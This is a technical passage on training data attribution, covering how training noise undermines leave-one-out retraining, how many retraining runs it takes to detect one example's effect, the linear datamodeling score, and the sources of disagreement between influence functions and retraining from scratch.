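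The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over 200 targets, and the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings. Unrelated rankings would have an overlap of 10%:

| Changed between the two sets | Digits: correlation | Digits: overlap | Letters: correlation | Letters: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.04 | 19% | 0.01 | 12% |
| Order of examples | 0.11 | 17% | 0.00 | 10% |
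| Batch size | 0.15 | 27% | 0.01 | 13% |

For the letters, scores from one seed were almost useless for predicting scores from another. Each score came from two training runs with the same starting weights, but this was not enough to make the scores reproducible across seeds. Batch size is a setting rather than a source of random noise, but the result for it matters to anyone who hopes to apply scores from one model to another trained slightly differently.

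K and Søgaard then averaged the scores over 20 networks, each with its own starting weights and order of examples, and compared the averages from two separate groups of 20. For the digits, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.60, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13. This suggests that a few large effects became clearer while the order of the rest remained mostly noise. For the letters, both correlations stayed within 0.01 of zero.

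Averaging also helped less than it should have if every target were equally noisy. With independent noise, a correlation of $\rho$ between single measurements becomes

$$\frac{20\rho}{1 + 19\rho}$$

between averages of 20, so 0.24 should have become about 0.86. A likely reason for the shortfall is that the targets differ. Some may have a few training images with large, stable effects, which a single network already shows fairly well, while others have effects so small that 20 networks are still too few.

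K and Søgaard also tried scores that take less computation, and most of these were much more stable across seeds than leave-one-out effects. They aren't necessarily more accurate, since a method can repeat the same mistake with every seed. But instability matters in practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave a tenth of their training images wrong labels, then looked for them by ranking images by how much training on each one affected the model's result for that same image. When they used scores from single models, the share of wrong labels they found varied widely from one model to the next.

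### Why fixing the seed may not help

An obvious remedy is to train with and without the example using the same seed, so that whatever the two runs have in common cancels. How well this works depends on how similar the two runs remain. If the target's loss has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, with or without the example, and paired runs have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the measured effect is

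$$\operatorname{Var}(L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}) = 2s^2(1-r).$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and the true effect is 0.005. If the runs are independent, $r$ is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14. Raising $r$ to 0.5 only reduces it to 0.1, the standard deviation of a single run. When $r$ is 0.9 it is 0.045, and even when $r$ is 0.99 it is 0.014, almost three times the effect.

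Sharing a seed is also easy to get wrong. If a researcher deletes one example from a list of 1,000 and shuffles the remaining 999 with the same seed, the new order may have little in common with the old one, so the two runs train on different batches from the first step. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by keeping the example in its batch and multiplying its loss by zero, which removes its gradient and leaves every other example in place.

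Even if the runs with and without an example use otherwise identical batches, their weights differ slightly after the first batch that should have contained it, and the remaining training can make that difference large. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. After short training, the two rates were further apart, at 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%.

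These rates give the correlation $r$ between the predicted labels of paired runs, pooled over the test images, because paired runs disagree $1-r$ times as often as independent runs. After 128 epochs, $r$ was about 0.01, so sharing a seed removed only about 1% of the noise variance. In the short training, $r$ was between about 0.12 and 0.18, still too low for pairing to help much. Removing an example disturbs training more than this tiny change to one weight does, so there is little reason to expect it to leave a higher correlation.

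Summers and Dinneen also changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The networks trained with and without this change differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch and by 10.42 after the third. Both were about 90% accurate by the end of training. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other weights, the final networks varied roughly as much as with any other source of noise. The rows of their earlier table are so similar because training amplifies any change to the weights in the same way, whatever its source.

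In *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) got the same result by changing only how the computer rounded each update. They multiplied the update by an odd number and then divided it by the same number, which changes nothing mathematically but can alter the last binary digit. With all seeds fixed, these rounding changes gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.17 from choosing different batches.

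Such a small error can grow if the learning rate is large enough. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies an error in the weights by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2, the error shrinks. If it is 2.5, the error changes sign and grows by half at every step, so a rounding error of one part in eight million becomes as large as the weight itself after about 40 steps. Sun and colleagues argue that networks move in and out of such unstable regions during training, which lets errors grow for a while without the run breaking down. When they made the learning rate small enough, the rounding errors shrank instead.

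Linear models with a bowl-shaped loss vary very little from one training run to the next. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy had a standard deviation across runs below 0.01 percentage points.

When the seed and the arithmetic are both fixed, the measured effect of removing an example from a neural network's training data is repeatable, but it may include a large jump that has little to do with that example. Much the same happens in a boosted tree with nearly tied splits. The network's jump changes with the seed, unlike the tree's, so averaging over seeds reduces it.

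### When paired seeds still help

How much a small change grows depends on when in training it happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image network up to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with identical batches and no other noise. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, to check whether both networks had settled in the same low region of the loss surface.

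At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different regions. After 0.5% of training, the same disturbances had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large ones still separated the networks. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports an early chaotic phase, which ended after about 100 to 500 steps in one network and about 2,500 in another.

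Leave-one-out retraining from scratch can't avoid this phase. Every example appears once in the first epoch, so leaving one out changes the weights almost immediately. In a run of 200 epochs, the first epoch is the first 0.5% of training. The example is also missing from every later epoch, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed their networks only once.

Even if the later phase of training is stable, individual predictions may not be reproducible. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of noise vary. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the noise was present from the start. The two results are compatible, because Summers and Dinneen added noise at every later step and measured accuracy, not whether the networks had reached the same region. Kwok and colleagues note that two networks in the same region can still perform differently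 on individual examples, which is where leave-one-out effects are usually measured.

Pairing is more likely to work when training starts from a network that has already learned something useful. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which trains such a network further on a new task, was usually far more stable than training from random weights. Among networks trained from scratch, wide and shallow ones were more stable, as were those trained with larger batches or a slower initial increase in the learning rate. Combining a wide, shallow network with the slower increase helped further but did not remove the early instability.

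Fine-tuned language models are a partial exception. For BERT, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, and on two of the tasks the most heavily pre-trained version was the most sensitive to disturbances. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. The variation can also depend heavily on model size. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

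Pairing runs by using the same seeds adds no training runs, so there is little reason not to do it, but researchers have to measure its benefit for each model and task. For instance, a researcher can train with and without one example on the same ten seeds, then compare the variance of the ten differences in loss with the variance of the losses. If the variance of the differences is about twice that of the losses, sharing seeds has not reduced the noise.

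## How many retrainings it takes to detect one example's effect

Averaging over training runs reduces noise, but slowly. To estimate the expected leave-one-out effect on one target, a researcher trains $R$ models with the example and $R$ without it, then subtracts one average loss from the other. If the runs are independent and the loss has a standard deviation of $s$ between them, the standard error of this difference is $s\sqrt{2/R}$.

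At the usual 5% level, an estimate counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect $d$, so an effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, a common standard known as 80% power, $d$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Setting $d = 2.80\,s\sqrt{2/R}$ and solving for $R$ gives the number of runs on each side:

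$$R = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of runs. The table assumes that $s$ is 0.1. Its last column shows how often someone who saw the loss of just one model could correctly guess whether the example was in its training data:

| True effect | Runs on each side | Correct guesses from one model |
|---|---|---|
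| 0.1 | 16 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 63 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1,570 | 52% |
| 0.001 | 157,000 | 50.2% |

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use this guessing game to define influence. The better a statistical test can tell models trained with an example from models trained without it, the more influential the example is. If both sets of losses follow normal distributions with the same spread, their measure is $\mu = d/s$, and the number of runs needed on each side is $15.7/\mu^2$. They write that measuring $\mu$ directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the data. By the formula, 500 runs on each side are enough to detect effects down to about $0.18\,s$. Ten runs on each side, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, are enough only for effects of at least $1.25\,s$.

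Pairing the runs by seed multiplies the required number by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between paired runs, but that correlation can be close to zero after long training. A researcher who tests many examples can also use the same full-data models in every comparison, as *LoRIF* did for its 50 removals. With enough full-data runs, their noise becomes negligible, and each example needs only about $7.85\,s^2/d^2$ runs of its own, which at best halves the required number.

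### Easy and hard targets

*How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation* (2022) reports that detecting an influential example takes many models. The exact number also depends on how difficult the test example is, and training noise makes that number hard to determine.

When the measure is whether a prediction is right or wrong, the number of runs needed under the formula depends on how difficult the target is. If a share $p$ of runs get the target right, the variance between runs is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. If removing an example lowers $p$ by one percentage point, detecting the change takes about 39,000 runs with the example and as many without it when $p$ starts at 50%, but about 2,300 of each when it starts at 99%.

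Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If a network labels a memorised image correctly in 90% of runs with the image in the training set and 40% of runs without it, about 11 runs of each kind are enough. Feldman and Zhang used a threshold of 15 points for influence on test images. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 150 runs of each kind if removing the training example lowers accuracy on the test image from 75% to 60%.

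### The cost grows with the cube of the dataset

A typical example's effect shrinks roughly as $1/n$, for the reasons given earlier, while nothing makes training noise shrink at the same rate. If $d = c/n$ for some constant $c$ and $s$ stays the same, the runs needed per example are

$$15.7\,\frac{s^2 n^2}{c^2},$$

and testing all $n$ examples takes $n$ times as many. Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and the typical effect is 0.05 with 1,000 training examples:

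| Training examples | Typical effect | Runs without each example | Runs to test every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 63 | 63,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 6,300 | 63 million |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 630,000 | 63 billion |

These totals leave out the shared full-data runs, which add little. Each run also takes longer on a larger dataset, so with a fixed number of epochs, total computation grows as $n^4$.

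The noise $s$ may fall somewhat as datasets grow. Even if it fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the runs needed per example would still grow in proportion to $n$, and the total across all examples as $n^2$. The exceptions are rare and memorised examples, whose effects don't shrink with $n$ as long as nothing similar is added to the dataset.

### Picking the largest estimate

People who measure every example usually want to find the ones with the largest effects, but noise alone can produce the largest estimates. If 50,000 training examples all have no effect on a target, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the largest estimate will typically be about 4.2 standard errors above zero, and the smallest about as far below.

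With $s = 0.1$ and 63 runs on each side, the standard error is 0.018, so the highest estimated effect among these 50,000 useless examples would be about 0.075. That is larger than the true effect of 0.05 that the experiment could detect 80% of the time. About 2,500 of the useless examples would appear significant at the 5% level.

A stricter threshold controls the false alarms but requires more runs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 50,000 tests below 5%, an estimate should count as an effect only if it lies at least 4.89 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, each side then needs $65.7\,s^2/d^2$ runs, about four times as many as before. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take 263 runs on each side instead of 63.

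Selecting the examples with the largest estimates also leads to overestimates of real effects. If true effects and errors are both normally distributed around zero, and the errors have three times the variance of the effects, then an example's true effect is on average a quarter of its estimate. Examples at the top of the ranking tend to have both large true effects and errors that raised their estimates, so their estimates will usually fall on new runs.

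Feldman and Zhang acknowledge this bias in their own search for influential pairs of training and test images, especially for pairs near the threshold. They ran the selection twice and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, about 82% of which appeared in both runs. The agreement is fairly good, but they were looking only for large effects and had trained thousands of networks.

### The linear datamodeling score

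Because single effects are so hard to measure, researchers who compare attribution methods mostly test them on much larger changes to the data. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each with the same fraction of the examples, and train a model on each. For every subset, they record the model's output $f$ on the target and predict that output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ that the attribution method gave to the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

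$$\text{LDS}(z_t) = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\Big(\big\{f(z_t;\,A(S_j))\big\},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}\Big).$$

They then average it over many targets.

Suppose a method gives four training examples scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Adding these scores predicts an output of 4 for a model trained on the first two examples, 1 for the first and last, and −2 for the last two. If the three retrained models' outputs come in the same order, the method's own score is 1, even if the outputs are quite different from the predictions.

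Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the score that grades a method. Fitting a separate score for every training example to the same kind of data may take tens or hundreds of thousands of models. Grading a method takes far fewer because a single number summarises all the examples.

The expected leave-one-out effect corresponds to the extreme case in which each subset lacks just one example. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) calculated the score for subsets of different sizes. The correlations dropped sharply for every method they tried, including their own, when only one example was missing.

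### How noise shrinks a correlation

Some of a low score can come from training noise, even if the method's predictions are perfect. Let $G$ be the prediction for a subset and $F$ the output averaged over all possible training runs on it. An experiment with $R$ runs per subset observes $F$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/R$. The noise is unrelated to $G$, so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. It does raise the variance of the outputs from $V$ to

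$$V + \frac{\sigma^2}{R} = V\left(1 + \frac{L}{R}\right), \qquad L = \frac{\sigma^2}{V},$$

where $L$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + L/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues trace this result to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations. It also works well for rank correlations, because Vary and colleagues found that the two kinds differed by at most about 0.02 across the 220 settings they checked.

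Their median ratios, mentioned earlier, come from random halves of each dataset. They used 300 subsets with 40 runs each for CIFAR-10, and 400 subsets with 20 runs each for the question-answering task (QNLI) and the Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The last three columns give the score that a perfect method would get, according to the formula, with different numbers of runs per subset:

| Dataset | Median noise-to-signal ratio | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
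|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Bae and colleagues used between 5 and 100 runs per subset, depending on the task, and noticed that several methods scored better with more runs, as the formula predicts.

More runs per subset leave less computation for additional subsets, so Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They estimate the noise variance from the spread of repeated runs on the same subset, subtract its share from the variance between subsets, and recalculate the correlation. Two runs per subset are enough for this correction. For instance, if a method scores 0.30 on CIFAR-10 with five runs per subset, its corrected score is 0.30/0.77, or 0.39.

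Two runs per subset also reproduced the usual five-run score as accurately as before, with two to five times fewer retrainings. A separate correction, for a bias caused by having few subsets, made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 on CIFAR-10. These savings are useful for grading attribution methods but not much help in finding influential examples, because the correction improves one average and leaves each example's own estimate as noisy as it was.

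### From half the dataset to one example

These subset ratios give a rough estimate of the ratio for one example if the examples' effects add up and have similar sizes. In a random subset that keeps a fraction $a$ of the data, each example is present with probability $a$, so an example with effect $d$ contributes a variance of $a(1-a)d^2$. All $n$ examples together contribute $n\,a(1-a)\,d^2$, so the noise-to-signal ratio for one example is $n\,a(1-a)$ times the ratio for subsets.

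With $a = 0.5$, as in all three experiments, the calculation gives:

| Dataset | Training examples | Multiplier | Ratio for one example | Runs on each side to detect a typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 43,000 | 670,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 12,500 | 2,400 | 37,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 1,164 | 450 | 7,100 |

Nobody has measured these single-example ratios, and they could be wrong by a large factor. The subsets all have the same size, so any effect that the examples share cancels out. The calculation therefore works only if helpful and harmful effects are roughly balanced. An example probably also matters more among 25,000 others than among 50,000, which would make the true ratios for the full datasets higher. The WikiText-2 figure is not quite comparable with the others, because Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every WikiText-2 subset and removed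 the noise that the subsets shared.

The assumption that effects are similar in size matters most. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 images accounted for all the variance between subsets and the other 99% had no effect, each image in the 1% would have ten times the effect it has under that assumption. Detecting it would take only a hundredth of the runs, about 6,700 on each side.

Even so, the calculation shows why scores fall to nearly zero when only one example is missing. With a ratio of 43,000 and 20 runs per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.02. With 100 subsets, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction for a single target, so no correction could recover the true value. Raising the perfect method's score to 0.5 would take about 14,000 runs per removed example.

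Averaging works when the model is small enough to retrain that many times. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and compared the actual effects of removing single examples with predicted ones. The effects were real but tiny, and with single runs the correlation was close to zero. It approached 0.9 as the number of seeds for each dataset rose into the hundreds, even though they chose seeds independently for the runs with and without each example.

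Intermediate results are harder to interpret. *LoRIF* reports correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 between leave-one-out effects on GPT-2 small, measured with 50 seeds per removal, and the scores of two attribution methods. If the ratio for one example were 100 in that experiment, even a perfect method would have reached a correlation of only 0.58.

### A test for whether noise hides the signal

A pilot experiment can show whether a full leave-one-out study is worth running. It needs a random sample of training examples, say 50, and several training runs without each of them, say 20. It needs no full-data runs, because it only compares the removals with each other. For one target:

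1. Calculate the average loss for each removed example, and the variance of the loss between that example's runs.
2. Average the 50 variances and divide by 20. The result, $V_{\text{noise}}$, is the variance that training noise alone would produce among the 50 average losses.
3. Calculate the actual variance among the 50 average losses, $V_{\text{total}}$.
4. Subtract $V_{\text{noise}}$ from $V_{\text{total}}$ to estimate the variance of the true effects.

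If the result is zero or negative, noise hides the signal, and the correction by Vary and colleagues returns a score of zero. With 50 examples, a positive result is still weak evidence of any signal if $V_{\text{total}}$ exceeds $V_{\text{noise}}$ by less than 35%, because $V_{\text{total}}$ will exceed $V_{\text{noise}}$ by more than that about one time in 20 even when none of the examples has an effect.

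If there is a signal, dividing its variance by $V_{\text{total}}$ gives the share of the variation in the estimates that is real. This share is also the expected correlation between these estimates and those from a repeat of the whole experiment with new seeds. Suppose the variance of the loss between runs is 0.01, $V_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.0005, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is 0.001. The signal's variance is then 0.0005, so half of the variation is real, and the noise-to-signal ratio for one run per example is 0.01/0.0005, or 20. Raising the real share to 90% requires a number of runs per example equal to nine times this ratio, or 180.

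If every removal uses the same 20 seeds, the researcher should first subtract each seed's average loss over the 50 removals, to remove the noise they share. The calculation should also cover many targets, since some may have a clear signal and others none.

For a single example that someone already suspects, a simpler pilot of ten runs with the example and ten without it gives a rough value of $s$, typically within about 20%. With a budget of $R$ runs on each side, any effect smaller than $2.8\,s\sqrt{2/R}$ will probably go undetected, and a non-significant result shows only that the effect is unlikely to be much larger than this threshold.

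A pilot on randomly chosen examples is likely to miss rare ones with large effects. If one training example in 1,000 has such an effect, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including one. A failed pilot is therefore a good reason not to rank the whole dataset, but it may still be worth testing a few suspected examples one by one.

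## Whether the approximations fail or the leave-one-out reference is too noisy

In neural networks, influence functions usually correlate poorly with leave-one-out retraining. Some researchers attribute this to errors in the influence estimates, and others to training noise in the retrained models. Others think the two methods measure different things.

Koh and Liang's close match between estimated and actual effects came from logistic regression, which is convex. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang sometimes measured the actual effect by training further from the finished model instead of training from scratch. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks. The accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty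 on large weights), the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the test example.

Many researchers turned to practical tests instead, such as the searches for wrong labels described earlier. But developers can't use these tests to check whether a change to the calculation has made it more accurate.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, turned leave-one-out retraining into an influence function in five steps and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each step:

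| Source of disagreement | Change at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the finished weights instead of the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | Add a penalty for moving away from the finished weights |
| Non-convergence gap | Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions |
| Linearisation error | Replace the actual response with a straight-line estimate |
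| Solver error | Approximate the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly |

The warm-start gap exists because retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while an influence function approximates only changes near the trained weights.

The proximity gap comes from damping. A network's loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so its Hessian may have no usable inverse. Damping fixes this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, but that is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the finished weights.

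The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Suppose a model predicts the same number for every target, and its 1,001 training labels average 50. Training stops when the prediction is 49. Removing a label of 60 then lowers the average to 49.99. If training continues without that label until it converges, the prediction rises by 0.99, almost entirely because of the extra training. The influence function computed at 49 instead gives a fall of 0.011.

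Bae and colleagues consider the effect of extra training a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining because they avoid it. But leave-one-out retraining also avoids it if both runs have the same length. Starting again from 40 and taking the same number of steps without the label gives 48.991, a fall of 0.009.

### The question influence functions answer

After the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence steps, what remains is a different retraining problem, whose solution Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. With $\theta^s$ for the finished weights and $f$ for the network's output, it is

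$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set. For squared error, $D_i$ is the squared difference between the new and old predictions, which doesn't depend on the training labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, which undoes some of the model's fit to that example. The last term is the damping penalty. Without damping, the solution in the stopped-model example is again a fall of 0.011.

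This function describes how a finished model would change if someone weakened its fit to one example while keeping everything else as close as possible to what it was. An influence function is a linear estimate of that change. The usual calculation combines damping with a simplified Hessian called the Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as the exact influence for this function rather than an approximation of ordinary influence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents it as a response to the poor results of the original method.

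Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of a range of models. The table gives the average distance between the outputs before and after each step. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
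| Small network, concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Linearisation and solver errors make up about 5% of the summed distances for the language model and less than 1% for the other networks in the table. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so better settings can't fully remove the disagreement. Depth had no clear effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found.

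A small distance is weak evidence of accuracy, because removing one example under these penalties hardly changes the outputs anyway. The correlations are more informative. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the rank correlations between the influence function's predicted changes in test loss and the measured ones were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
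|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The ordinary correlations with the proximal Bregman response were between 0.81 and 0.99. The correlation for LeNet was 0.93, so the estimates probably captured the larger effects correctly but ranked many of the small ones in the wrong order.

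The calculation therefore gives fairly accurate answers to a question that was chosen to fit it. High agreement in the last column shows that linearisation and solver errors are small, but not that the answers are worth knowing. Someone who wants to know why a model learned a behaviour may care about an example that changed the direction of training early on, even if other examples now support the same behaviour. Retraining from scratch could reveal that example's role, while a method that starts from the finished model could easily miss it.

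The experiment also can't show whether the approximations estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining or the reference is too noisy. Bae and colleagues gave each retrained network the same starting weights as the original and, for the original number of epochs, the same batch order. Jordan's experiments showed that even a tiny change at the start can make two such networks disagree almost as often as networks with different seeds. Bae and colleagues retrained only once per removed example, so the warm-start gap includes the random variation from that run. If the noise-to-signal ratio were 100, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with single runs. With 20 removals, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.23, positive or negative, so the near-zero values in the first column don't show which explanation is right.

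### Local and global changes

Nguyen and colleagues averaged leave-one-out effects over ten runs for the 150 digits with varying starting weights, and the averages still did not correlate with the average scores from any of four other measures. These were influence functions, the dot product of the two gradients, the cosine of the angle between them, and the change in loss on the test image after one additional training step on an image.

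The other three scores did correlate considerably with the effect of one additional step. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these methods measure a local change to an existing model, whereas leave-one-out retraining measures a global change that affects all of training. This conclusion is consistent with the warm-start gap.

But ten runs may be too few to show a correlation. The experiment's 135,000 pairs of images make the measured correlation precise, but they don't reduce the noise in each ten-run average. If the noise-to-signal ratio were 1,000, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.10 with those averages. Repeating the leave-one-out measurements with ten more runs would have shown how closely the two sets of measurements agree.

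Except for the cosine, the methods' scores varied most for the same pairs as the leave-one-out scores did. These methods therefore give some information about retraining, but not about the direction or size of its effects.

### Noisy, not broken

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They say a low correlation with single retrained models doesn't show that a method has failed, because even a method that correctly predicts the distribution of models can't predict which one a particular run will produce.

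The concrete-strength experiment mentioned earlier used a network with eight inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units. Each run took 580 steps with batches of 32, roughly 20 passes through the data. Runs with an example removed had the same number of steps, so differences in training length couldn't distort the comparison. The quantity measured was the network's output on one fixed target.

The average outputs for different removals differed so little that the differences were visible only in a magnified plot. Even so, the correlation with the predictions rose from near zero for single runs to almost 0.9 when outputs were averaged over hundreds of seeds.

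A noise-to-signal ratio of about 100 would produce much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.10 for one run and 0.89 for 400 runs. Bae and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between influence functions and retraining from scratch on the same concrete data, with one run per removal. They used a different network and training schedule, but noise alone could explain a result like theirs.

The predictions in this experiment came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights after step $t$ change as the example loses weight. Then

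$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch. The last factor, $g_t$, is the example's share of the batch gradient, or zero if the example isn't in the batch. Each appearance of the example adds to the effect, and the curvature then shrinks or amplifies what earlier appearances contributed. Because it follows the whole of training, the method asks nearly the same question as leave-one-out retraining.

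The experiment therefore shows that a signal exists and that a derivative can detect it, but it doesn't test influence functions directly. A poster by Mlodozeniec and colleagues attributes influence functions' poor leave-one-out results to a lack of samples. Its main support is a theorem. If training converges to a local minimum, and the learning rate and loss surface meet some conditions, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function, except for a component along flat directions of the surface. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training.

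If unrolled differentiation had a correlation of 0.9 with both influence functions and average retraining, for the same networks and targets, the correlation between influence functions and retraining could be as low as 0.62, which is still far above the values that started the dispute. But the theorem concerns long training, and the leave-one-out networks were small and trained for only 580 steps.

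### Why fixed seeds do not settle it

If noise were the whole problem, removing all randomness from training might solve it. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, using BERT on a sentiment task and an image network on CIFAR-10. They took a saved model, slightly reduced the weight of one of 32 training examples, and continued training with the same batches and random numbers for dropout. At each step, they compared the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted changes. They repeated the whole experiment 25 times for BERT and nine times for the image network.

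For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the image network, it was never as high and declined steadily. The distance between the weights with and without the change grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates so far. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only what happens over a limited number of further training steps, and that comparing them with retraining from scratch is a mistake.

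But a fixed seed only makes one run's jump repeatable. A derivative can fail to predict the jump for every seed and still predict the average over seeds, so these results don't contradict those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They suggest that averaging could take a lot of computation in large networks, because if the derivatives also grow during training there, estimating their average will take more runs.

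The theory behind the experiment supports a narrower use of influence functions. Schioppa and colleagues prove that an influence function can describe a nearby stationary point of the changed loss, where the gradient is zero, even if the loss isn't convex. The theory can't guarantee that retraining will reach that point.

The local question also has practical uses. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. With BERT, this corrected far more predictions than relabelling random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction. With the image network, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

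### Exact answers that still disagree

Li and colleagues avoided both training noise and approximation error in an experiment with logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. They trained the model on 20,000 pictures of clothing, with a small weight penalty, until the gradient was practically zero, and ranked 1,000 training examples by their effect on each of 1,000 targets.

They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

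| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 1% | 94% |
| Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 11% | 59% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 2% | 91% |
| One training step and full re-optimisation | 0.043 | 48% | 38% |
| Effect on the loss and on the raw class score | 0.408 | 30% | 79% |

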